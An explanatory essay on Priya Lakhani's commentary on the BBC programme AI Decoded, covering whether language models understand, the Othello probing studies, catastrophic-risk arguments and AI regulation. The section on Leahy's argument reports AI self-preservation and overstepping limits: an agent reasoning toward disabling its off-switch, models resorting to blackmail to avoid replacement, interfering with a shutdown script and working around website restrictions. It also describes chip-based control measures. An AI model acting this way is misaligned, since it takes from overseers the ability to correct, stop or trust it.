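# Priya Lakhani on AI hype and risk in the BBC programme AI Decoded

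## Who Priya Lakhani is and what record exists of her broadcasts

Priya Lakhani is the founder and chief executive of CENTURY Tech, a company that sells AI learning tools, and a commentator on *AI Decoded*, a BBC News programme about artificial intelligence. She has advised the UK government on technology, on and off, since 2019. On air she has talked about what chatbots can do, how dangerous AI might become and what governments should do about it. The known record of her words is the text of two broadcasts, from February and November 2024.

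The programme's arguments rely on a few technical terms. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of such material. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a generative AI system that learns to predict text. Compute means the chips and processing power used to train and run these systems. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.

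One dispute about AI is whether to prioritise existential risk or near-term harms. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Near-term harms are damage from AI already in use, such as deception, job loss or biased output. They include deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) defined deepfakes slightly more loosely, as content that uses generative AI to mimic someone's likeness or voice, which would include a clone the person had agreed to. In 2024, when more than 2 billion voters in 50 countries were due to vote, the worry was about deepfakes made without consent.

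### From the bar to an AI company

Lakhani began as a barrister and in 2008 founded a fresh cooking-sauce business, according to India Abroad's *Priya Lakhani joins UK's Council for Science and Technology*. She founded CENTURY in 2013. Her profile at the speaker agency JLA, *Priya Lakhani*, says that the company personalises lessons for pupils, gives teachers real-time information on pupils' progress, and operates in more than sixty countries. The news agency PTI reported in ThePrint's *Indian-origin edtech chief Priya Lakhani on new UK panel for future tech* that CENTURY's customers include colleges, universities and employers as well as schools. These accounts describe a career in law and business and mention no research in machine learning. Her experience of AI comes from building a product with it and selling that product to schools.

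Speaker agencies that offer Lakhani for events wrote much of the available material about her, and their pages become outdated. London Speaker Bureau's *Priya Lakhani Interview* still lists her as a member of the UK government's AI Council, which last met in June 2023. The government's own pages are a better source for her public appointments.

Lakhani was a member of the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers. The UK government announced her membership in May 2019 in *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, and her own declaration dates it from August 2019 to July 2023. According to the government's *AI Council* page, the council worked to support the growth of AI in Britain and encourage its adoption, and one of its three main areas of focus was "tackling negative perceptions" of the technology. Other members came from companies that sold AI, including DeepMind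 and Faculty, though all members sat as individuals. When the members' terms ran out, the government credited the council, in its *AI Council* (2023) notice, with a key role in the National AI Strategy and the white paper on AI regulation.

Lakhani's closest contact with regulation came between December 2022 and March 2023. PTI reported that she was one of five industry experts on a new panel to speed up emerging technologies. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, led the work. Lakhani and Matt Clifford were the two experts who supported him on the digital report, according to the official response to the UK government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*.

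The UK government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) proposed three stages for regulating a new technology: flexibility at first, then supervised experiments, then international harmonisation once the technology has settled. It reported industry's view that "there is a greater risk from regulating too early". Its first recommendation was to open a sandbox for AI within six months, where firms could try products on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed and no threat of fines. Its second was that the government should let AI developers mine publicly available text, data and images for any purpose, including copyrighted material, and enforce intellectual property rights against what the models produce. A third recommendation was to open more public data to companies.

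The review also proposed protections. It called for a code of practice, labels on images that AI had generated or altered, and clearer guidance for AI firms on their legal duties to copyright holders, and it encouraged watermarking. Vallance presented the report, and no part of it is attributed to Lakhani, so it can't be treated as a statement of her opinions. It does show the kind of policy work she had been close to a year before she discussed regulation on the BBC.

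Lakhani's latest and most senior post is on the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The UK government (2025) announced her as one of eight new members on 3 February 2025. The Council's *Membership* page lists her, and the change log for its register of interests, which runs to 24 September 2026, records her arrival and no departure.

The Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests* lists Lakhani's earlier public appointments, including a non-executive seat at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport that ended in April 2023. All of them had finished by July 2023, and her next began in February 2025. Both broadcasts from which her words survive fell between those dates, when she was running CENTURY and held no public post that the register records.

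### What she stands to gain

The register lists her as chief executive of CENTURY and a shareholder in it. She also declares holdings in a company called Enterprise Alumni and in stock-market trackers, but these are small and hardly matter here. CENTURY earns more when schools and employers take up AI, and less when fear or regulation holds them back, so her financial interest is relevant to anything she says in favour of adoption.

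Her company's stake in AI regulation depends on the rule. A licensing regime for companies that train the largest models would not directly affect a firm that sells learning software, but rules on children's data or automated decisions in classrooms would. So she has more obvious money at stake in those rules than in the argument over human extinction, where her company's interest is mostly in how the public feels about AI.

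A vendor's interest doesn't always favour hype, either. A head teacher who thinks ChatGPT makes things up may be readier to pay for something built for the classroom. Two guests from 2wai, a company whose talking avatar of Shakespeare tutors schoolchildren, appeared on an edition of BBC News' *AI Decoded* (2025) about education, shown on 7 June. One of them made distrust of the big models part of the pitch, assuring viewers that the firm did not rely entirely on the language models "out there" because it liked to control content where children were concerned. Lakhani's scepticism about chatbots may be sincere and well founded, but it doesn't count as testimony against her own interest.

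Lakhani also has a commercial interest as a speaker. JLA offers her to conferences on AI and on "Transformation & Change", and London Speaker Bureau promises on its page that she will help companies catch the "AI train" before it leaves. People who sell advice on disruption do better when disruption seems close. That doesn't show whether any given argument of hers is right, but it suggests that her claims about how useful AI is and how soon organisations must adopt it need the closest checking.

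### The programme

*AI Decoded* started as a weekly segment of *The Context*, a BBC News programme that Christian Fraser presents. The panel discussed that week's press stories about AI. It later became a separate half-hour programme. On his website, Fraser describes it as a weekly panel discussion on one theme with the programme's resident experts, meant to break down barriers between the public and a technology that few people work with. He says millions watch it on YouTube.

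The segment's start date is uncertain. One speaker agency dates Lakhani's role to as early as 2023, while someone on the February 2024 broadcast calls the segment new. A launch in late 2023 would fit both, but no BBC document confirms it. The date it became a separate programme is almost as uncertain. TheTVDB, a television database, numbers *AI Decoded* from an edition of 27 April 2025 about whether AI can understand language. Fraser's website, which has a 2024 copyright line, already describes a half-hour programme, but that description may not date from 2024. The segment probably grew to half an hour first and got its own entry in the listings later.

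The other regular is Stephanie Hare, a researcher and broadcaster who wrote *Technology Is Not Neutral*. The Law Society of Scotland's *Dr Stephanie Hare* says that she co-presents the programme and previously worked at Accenture, the data company Palantir and the consultancy Oxford Analytica. Titles on the show are used loosely and do not indicate a ranking. The presenter of the June 2025 edition called Hare a "regular AI Decoded contributor", while the BBC's listing for *Stephen Fry Meets Godfather of AI* (2025) calls her co-host. Lakhani's entry in the register also says "co-host", London Speaker Bureau calls her a "correspondent", and JLA says only that she is part of the team.

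The half-hour format limits what a panellist can say. The June 2025 edition opened with articles from the Daily Sabah, the Guardian and Bloomberg, so the programme still reviewed the press after the old segment had ended. A filmed report by Hare followed, and the presenter then brought in four people to share the remaining time. At one point she warned that less than a minute was left for a topic. A remark made under those conditions is usually a reaction to somebody else's headline, and it may lack caveats because time was short.

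### Which broadcasts have her in them

Two editions certainly do. Their dates are estimates based on the news the panel discusses, so each could be slightly off. Both fall on a Thursday, as does the April 2024 edition on fake news. A weekly item would produce that pattern, so it mildly supports the dates. The table also includes two later editions whose line-ups are at least partly known.

| Date | Subject | Who took part |
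|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 (inferred) | The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's views on whether language models understand | Lakhani speaks |
| 25 April 2024 | Fake news | Panel unknown |
| 14 November 2024 (inferred) | Catastrophic risk and regulation | Lakhani speaks; Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, is a guest |
| 7 June 2025 | Education | Hare, Mairead Pratschke, Gary Shoefield and Calum Worthy; the presenter does not introduce Lakhani |
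| 8 November 2025 | Stephen Fry meets the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | Fraser and Hare; the listing does not mention Lakhani |

Leahy came back for an edition called "Is AI an Existential Risk?", which TheTVDB dates to 18 October 2025. He and Lakhani appear together in an earlier edition, but anyone searching for that exchange will probably find the later one first.

It is unclear whether Lakhani appeared at all in 2025 or 2026. JLA's profile still listed her as part of the team in November 2026, but the London Speaker Bureau page suggests that the present tense in such profiles may be unreliable. The register's entry, last reviewed in January 2025, is firmer evidence that she considered herself a co-host at the start of that year, but it doesn't cover the months after.

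Lakhani's absence from three episode lists is weak evidence that she had left the programme. TheTVDB describes 25 editions up to February 2026, an unofficial copy of the BBC's *AI Decoded* episode guide runs to April 2026, and an unofficial copy of the BBC's *AI Decoded* list was current in June 2026. None of them names her, but none names Hare either, and Hare was a regular. The blurbs advertise the week's star guest or topic and leave out the regulars, and for three dates in early 2026 the BBC guide has only a stock line about exploring the world of AI.

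Her absence from the education edition is more suggestive. The programme was about selling AI to schools, which has been her business since 2013, and the presenter introduced a full panel without her. She may have been busy, or the producers may have seen a problem with having one vendor assess another's product. One edition can't show that she had stopped appearing.

### How far to trust the captions

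The words of both Lakhani broadcasts come from automatic speech-to-text transcripts, which have no speaker names and contain some misheard words. The captions for the 2025 education edition have similar faults. In the opening seconds, for example, they render the presenter's "welcome to AI Decoded" as "welcome to ia decoded".

A slip like that is harmless because any reader can correct it, but not knowing who is speaking is a bigger problem. In the same captions, the presenter has been talking with Pratschke about misbehaving chatbots when someone interrupts to say "we took that very seriously" and describes an in-house process called "fed brain". The "we" must be 2wai, but two men from 2wai were in the studio, and the captions don't show which of them is speaking or whether he actually said "fed brain".

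Lakhani's lines in the captions also have to be identified from context. The attribution is reliable if the presenter calls her by name and an answer follows, and nearly as reliable if the speaker mentions running an education company. A short interjection during crosstalk could be anybody's. The captioning software also guesses where sentences end, so a sarcastic question can appear as a flat assertion. The recording would settle most of these doubts. Where only the captions are available, a brief quotation next to a clear cue is safe enough, but a longer passage is better paraphrased, with her name left off any line that another panellist might have spoken.

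## Whether language models understand what they say

Lakhani appeared on the programme in February 2024, about three days after Geoffrey Hinton lectured at Oxford on whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence. Hinton is a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, and he had left Google the year before to speak out about AI's risks. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) dates the lecture to 19 February and emphasises his warning that machines might take control. The panel was discussing a Financial Times column by John Thornhill, which Today in the Markets reposted. The column also highlighted what Hinton told his audience about language models: "I am making a very strong claim that these models do understand."

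Lakhani explained the claim, then reported the opposing view that a language model finds statistical patterns in text and outputs probabilities. She sided with Hinton's critics but said people must still heed his warnings. These positions are consistent, since a system could do great harm without understanding anything.

### Hinton's case

Hinton's argument starts from a tiny language model that he built in 1985 to reconcile two theories of meaning. One theory holds that a word's meaning is a bundle of features. Hinton told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that a cat, for example, is animate, hairy and about the size of a breadbox. The other theory holds that meaning lies in a word's relations to other words. The 1985 model turned each word into features, let those features interact to predict the next word, and used its errors to adjust both steps. It could complete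 sentences it had never seen without storing any sentences, according to the abstract of a 2025 talk in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* series.

*AI之父辛顿最新演讲* (2024), a blogger's walkthrough of Hinton's Oxford slides, includes his family-tree example. Old-style AI would need a written rule such as "the husband of X's mother is X's father". Hinton's network received a person and a relation and learned to predict the right relative without such rules. He regards today's chatbots as descendants of that network. Research & Development World quotes him as saying "it's not just autocomplete", because chatbots predict the next word from the features of all the words before it.

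Hinton thinks these models are the best account anyone has of how humans understand language, so he sees no ingredient of understanding that people have and the models lack. He does not think a chatbot's inventions show that it lacks understanding. He calls them confabulation, the psychologists' word for false memories that a person sincerely reports, and points out that human witnesses also confabulate.

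The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that people have an inborn capacity for language that machines lack. Hinton answers that chatbots begin with no knowledge of language and end up with excellent grammar. This shows that a learner can get grammar from text alone, given enough of it, but a child hears a tiny fraction of what a chatbot trains on and may well need the inborn capacity Chomsky describes.

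The critics' description is also incomplete. Everyone, including Hinton, agrees that language models output probabilities. They disagree about whether the models produce these using only a huge stock of correlations between words or something more like a working model of what the words are about.

### The Othello experiment

The best evidence Lakhani gave for Hinton's side was an experiment with the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares away from where the disc lands, so a list of moves doesn't show who holds which square.

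Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as ChatGPT's on such lists. It received each move as one of 60 symbols, one per playable square, and had no information about the board or the rules. Its only task was to predict the next move. After training on 20 million randomly generated legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

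They then looked inside the network with probes. A probe is a small separate program used to predict something from a network's internal numbers, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers, leaving the list of moves alone, until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats such results as strong evidence that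 the network computes a representation of the board and uses it, which seems right.

Lakhani's summary, that the model learned the rules, needs correcting. The probes recovered the state of the board, a running record of which player holds each square. Li and colleagues did not find a set of rules inside the network, though the moves it predicted were nearly always legal. Its training games were random, so it had no training in how to win. It was also a specialist network with about 25 million adjustable numbers, trained on no English text, so its success can't be credited to ChatGPT.

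Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, have since tested the network on the rules more directly. They found that its chance of producing an illegal move stays low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at the 58th move. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.01% because it covers every move the network might pick, not only its top-ranked one. Probes could also distinguish legal from illegal moves, though Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses that information.

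### Replications and a serious challenge

Later work has supported the finding that the model represents the Othello board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that even the simplest kind of probe can read the board if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reported 99.4% accuracy with such a probe. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of several famous probing results a program could have guessed from the input alone. Such guessing could largely explain some of them, but not the Othello result.

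Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 2.8–6.2%, and to 22–37% on real championship games, of which there are far fewer. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

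The evidence most damaging to Hinton's side comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether a network that had learned Othello would use the board when it learned something new. They gave trained networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position, then checked whether the networks treated two sequences of moves that led to the same position alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ChatGPT-type network scored 0.703, and an identical network that had not been trained on Othello scored 0.708. When they trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks had apparently kept only as much information about the board as their original task required.

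The same team trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law that differed for each sample of solar systems, even though Newton's law applies to all of them.

The Othello work refutes the claim that predicting the next symbol can only produce surface correlations. It isn't enough to support Hinton's conclusion that language models understand, if understanding includes being able to use knowledge for a new purpose. How far the result applies to language is even less certain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes probes that read the locations of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2, a model trained on language, but a probe's success alone doesn't show that the model uses that information.

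### The duck test

Lakhani also raised the duck test, the idea that something that looks and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. For chatbots, the question is whether simulated understanding differs in practice from real understanding. If a model answered every question as a person with understanding would, a user would have no practical reason to care about the difference.

But nobody observes every question. The orbit network passes the test when asked where a planet will be next, and fails when asked about force. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work that found something similar in an Othello network trained on championship games. It predicted legal moves well, but produced mostly invalid games once the researchers swapped a small share of the moves for other legal ones. Simulated understanding can therefore differ from real understanding in practice. The difference shows up in unfamiliar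 cases, and a short demonstration is unlikely to contain many of them.

### The week ChatGPT talked nonsense

Lakhani had recent evidence that supported the critics. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with gibberish. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* quoted one reply that included the words "glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth".

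Her account of the fault brought in "temperature", a setting that controls how adventurous a model is in choosing words. The model gives each candidate word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all candidate words

A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, and a high one shrinks them. Suppose a model is completing "The cat sat on the" and has only three candidates for the next word.

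| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 96% | 80% | 59% |
| chair | 3% | 15% | 26% |
| moon | under 1% | 5% | 15% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of "moon" from one in twenty to about one in seven. A real model chooses from many thousands of candidates for every word, and each odd choice becomes part of the text it continues. At a high enough temperature, the output becomes incoherent.

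Temperature was therefore a sensible guess, but OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the problem to a bug that arrived with an update. A model handles words as numbers, and when picking words ChatGPT "chose slightly wrong numbers" because the low-level programs that do the arithmetic gave incorrect results on some arrangements of chips. A commenter in the forum thread *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT* thought the effect might be roughly equivalent to a higher temperature, so Lakhani's explanation was close to the symptom, though wrong about the cause. OpenAI posted its explanation early on 22 February, probably the day of the broadcast, and she may not have seen it.

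The episode is weaker evidence against understanding than it seemed at the time. It shows that ChatGPT picks its words by weighted chance, which OpenAI's note confirms. But a fault in the arithmetic would garble the output regardless of what the model had worked out beforehand.

Much the same is true of the week's other embarrassment, which Lakhani also commented on. Google paused Gemini's ability to create images of people after it produced historically absurd ones, such as Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google attributed this largely to its own tuning, which pushed Gemini to show a range of people even when that made no sense for the request. The failure is stronger evidence of Google's hasty testing than of what the model understood.

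### What the models could do by late 2026

Hare, the programme's other regular, said in January 2024 that 2023 had been the year of hype and that 2024 would supply the proof. A month later, two of the best-known AI products failed in public in the same week. That was a poor start, but proof of this kind concerns what AI can do, and the sceptics of early 2024 have since turned out to be mostly wrong about that.

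The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

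If "it only finds patterns" was a prediction that language models could never do original intellectual work, it was wrong. Claude had no known proof to copy, and an argument that merely sounds right doesn't pass Lean's checks. The phrase describes the mechanism as accurately as it did in 2024, because Claude still generates text by assigning probabilities to what comes next, but that description rules out very little about what a model can do.

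Some of the reaction to the proof was about understanding, but mostly about whether people could understand it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is almost unreadable, and Alpöge admitted to padding it as a joke. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight. That is a reasonable thing to want from mathematics, but it doesn't settle whether Claude understood what it was doing, since a brilliant person can also be impossible to follow.

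The Othello and orbit networks made little use of what they had learned once the task changed, so the side Lakhani took was defensible as a view about understanding, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting what was coming. Her advice to heed Hinton's warnings doesn't depend on who is right about understanding. Yudkowsky worried that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work on anything with a definite test of success, including making AI better at building AI.

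## Catastrophic risk and how to regulate AI

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, argued on the programme in mid-November 2024 that AI could end human control of the future. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems, and said that humans have power over chimpanzees because their brains are better, though only modestly. If companies build machines smarter than people and nobody controls them, he argued, the machines will decide what happens next.

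### The longer version of Leahy's argument

*The Compendium*, an online document that Leahy wrote with Alfour and three other colleagues, explains how AI might go from its current level to one far above ours. They concede that nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, so they base their argument on AI's steady takeover of human tasks. They think a shortage of resources holds AI back more than a shortage of ideas. They expect it eventually to be able to do everything a person can do on a computer, including AI research. AI could then improve itself until humans could no longer control it. They expect such systems to be indifferent to us rather than hateful, and note that humans have driven many species to extinction without malice.

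In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, recorded the day before the 2024 US election, Leahy explained why he thinks AI is so hard to control. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, which Leahy compares to rewarding a dog. A dog that has already had breakfast will beg the next person downstairs for another, because it has learned that deceiving people sometimes gets it food. He accepts that feedback works well enough for a chatbot that is nice most of the time, but a superintelligent system, which he compares to a government with a mind of its own, would need to be far more reliable.

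The chimpanzee comparison is weaker than it sounds on television, and the research group AI Impacts lists several objections to it. Human power may come less from individual brains than from our ability to store knowledge and pass it on. Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't dominated them. Powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out.

The objection about culture isn't very comforting, because software can copy what it has learned to another machine far faster than a teacher can teach a pupil. The point about beetles is a bigger problem for Leahy, because if intelligence alone doesn't bring dominance, he has to explain why a clever machine would use its intelligence to take over.

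### Would a machine want anything?

Someone on the panel raised almost exactly that problem, objecting that machines need not have the biological drives that humans have. The context suggests the speaker was Lakhani, though the captions don't confirm it.

Leahy replied that intelligence is separate from emotion. He's right that a machine can be capable without having feelings, as chess programs are, but this doesn't answer the objection. A highly intelligent machine that wanted nothing would be no threat to anybody, and if intelligence and drives are separate, there is less reason to expect an intelligent machine to grab power.

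A better reply is that almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI agent that books freight succeeds 90% of the time if left running. If there is a one-in-five chance that someone will switch it off before it starts, its chance of success falls to 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Disabling the switch would bring that back to 90%. The agent doesn't need to fear death to work this out. It only needs to be able to plan and to have no other aim that outweighs finishing the job. Extra money and computers would also help it, as they would with most other jobs.

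Developers might prevent the problem at that last condition. They could train an agent to treat human correction as more important than any task, which would change the result of its calculation. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk that first appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is pessimistic about this. It argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing which goal it will have is no reason for optimism. But developers train for some goals and against others, so the danger depends on how well that training works.

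Even a badly trained system might prefer a deal to a fight. One argument in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade. Another is that a single powerful agent with no regard for people would plausibly try to take control, but that the outcome is much harder to predict if AIs don't act together or if they care about people a little. But bargaining only protects people while they have something to offer or can do some damage. Humans don't negotiate with chimpanzees, so a lot depends on how wide the gap between AI and humans becomes.

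In November 2024 most of this was theory. Since then, researchers have seen behaviour in AI agents that fits parts of it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, placed in a fictional office, sometimes resorted to blackmail when they were given information about a plan to replace them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that some models interfered with a shutdown script to continue solving maths problems, much like the freight agent. The researchers designed both situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

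In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company judged the impact minimal.

These incidents fall far short of a machine taking over the world, but they weaken the drives objection. The models have no biological drives, yet some still bypassed limits that kept them from finishing a task.

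### Denmark's guide and the small retailer

Lakhani's question about regulation was much more practical. Denmark had produced a guide to complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and she asked whether the testing requirements would burden a small retailer. She had an interest in the answer as the head of a company that sells AI, but the question is fair, because a shop with six employees can't hire compliance staff as a large company can.

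Leahy answered with the example of the 2008 financial crisis. He was worried about growth that creates systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one place brings down everything connected to it. Before 2008, banks' mortgage business looked like healthy growth. When it went wrong, the losses spread to people who had never taken out a risky loan, and taxpayers paid for the rescue.

The comparison is a good argument for regulating the companies that build the most powerful models, but a weak one for making a shop test its chatbot, which the Act mostly doesn't require. The main rule for an ordinary customer-service chatbot is that customers should know they are dealing with a machine. The heavy testing duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and fall mainly on the company that develops the system. A retailer that used such software to hire staff would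 have lighter duties, such as making sure a person oversees it.

The high-risk list also includes software that assesses pupils' learning and uses the results to steer what they study. An education company selling such software in the EU would therefore face stricter rules than Lakhani's retailer.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and these come closest to Leahy's concern. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies do not yet face the testing burden that Lakhani asked about.

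### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Lakhani also discussed why California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 that September. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 calculations to train, along with modified versions in which another company had invested $10 million. Developers would have had to put in place safeguards against catastrophic harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that they would also have needed to be able to turn off models under their direct control.

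In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated AI models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules, which could give the public "a false sense of security". A large model would face strict standards even for its most basic functions. He also warned that the bill might curtail innovation, and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

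Newsom also accepted that there was a problem to solve. He agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Anyone who cites the veto as a victory for leaving AI alone is ignoring this part of his position.

His reasons don't fit together very well, because a law covering dangerous small models would reach more developers than SB 1047 did and could easily do more harm to innovation. The message was also a public statement, and his state's most famous industry had opposed the bill, so innovation may have mattered more to him than the wording suggests.

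A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require a shut-off. Newsom had objected to a size test in 2024, but SB 53 still defines the models it covers by a threshold of 10^26 calculations. The strictest duties also depend on a company's revenue.

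### Regulating AI through chips

Enforcing a rule based on 10^26 calculations requires a way to check who has made that many. In February 2024 Lakhani praised a newly published paper that offers one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate advanced AI through the chips that train and run it.

Chips are easier to control than trained models, which anyone who has one can copy and send abroad. Because chips are physical objects, a government can count them and keep them from particular buyers. Training a leading model can take thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which uses a great deal of electricity and is difficult to hide. Very few companies can design or make the best chips, so a regulator would have only a few companies to watch.

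Most AI developers rent chips from cloud services, mainly those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Sastry and colleagues suggest that these services could check who their customers are, as banks do, and report very large jobs to a regulator. If a model caused serious harm, the regulator could work with the cloud company to shut the model down and find out who had released it.

Manufacturers could give each chip a unique identifier, and sellers could record every transfer in an international registry. Inspectors could then look for missing chips. Secretly making unregistered chips would be very hard, because very few factories can produce chips close to the best.

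To allow remote shut-off, a small extra processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate that a regulator would renew from time to time. Without a valid certificate, the chip would slow down or stop working. The same technology could require several parties to approve a very large training run before the chips would start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

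Sastry and colleagues call these hardware controls highly speculative and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable, so Lakhani was praising something closer to a list of options than a proposal. The authors warn that criminals, or even an AI system that had escaped control, could exploit a remote off-switch. They also warn that governments could abuse their power over chips and that spies would want the information regulators collected. To limit the damage, the authors would exempt small-scale computing and use chip controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

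They also acknowledge that computing power is a rough measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and a narrow model can be dangerous even if it uses few chips. Newsom made the second point about SB 1047 seven months later.

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that AGI could probably be built with no more computing power than GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. He thought a single gaming graphics card might be enough with a perfect algorithm. If he's right, chip controls can only buy time, although he says that buying time is the first thing governments should do.

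American policy has since moved in both directions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 calculations, a level that no publicly known model had reached when Sastry and colleagues wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, his administration dropped a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports to much of the world, while members of Congress introduced a bill to require exported chips to be able to report their location. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly opposed kill switches in August 2025, saying that hackers could exploit them. Sastry and colleagues had raised the same concern, though Nvidia also had a commercial interest in opposing the switches.

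### Whether the warnings are a distraction

Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, thinks worry about AGI distracts from other risks. Lakhani, who had advised viewers to heed Hinton's warnings, was more open to considering both kinds of risk.

In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic AI risk, Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen bills about specific, known risks from AI. This is some evidence that concern about catastrophe doesn't prevent action on near-term harms, though it comes from only one state in one year.

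Alegre's point is stronger for broadcasting, because a short programme that gives ten minutes to extinction has ten fewer for biased software or job losses. But extinction risk and present harms overlap. An AI agent that works around a restriction on a website is causing a problem now and is also a small example of the loss of control that Leahy fears.

Hare had doubts about one of the people warning about AI, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. There are good reasons to be suspicious when the head of an AI company gives such warnings. They make the company's product sound powerful, and strict licensing could keep smaller competitors out of the market. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, list this effect on competition among the objections to licensing.

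Leahy distrusts Altman for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks AI companies play down the danger in public to avoid binding rules. In the interview, he complained that Altman had written in 2015 about a threat to humanity's survival, then let a US senator take this to mean a threat to jobs. Leahy also said that his money doesn't really depend on anyone, which overstates his independence, since he runs an AI safety company. Hinton, who left Google to speak out, is a better witness on this point than either of them.

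## Deepfakes, jobs, military use and company power

Lakhani made her fullest argument about jobs in February 2024, when the panel discussed an article from the advertising trade press. Its author assured readers that human creativity was irreplaceable. Lakhani disagreed, arguing that firms would cut labour costs where they could, and noted that the author's agency had clients to reassure.

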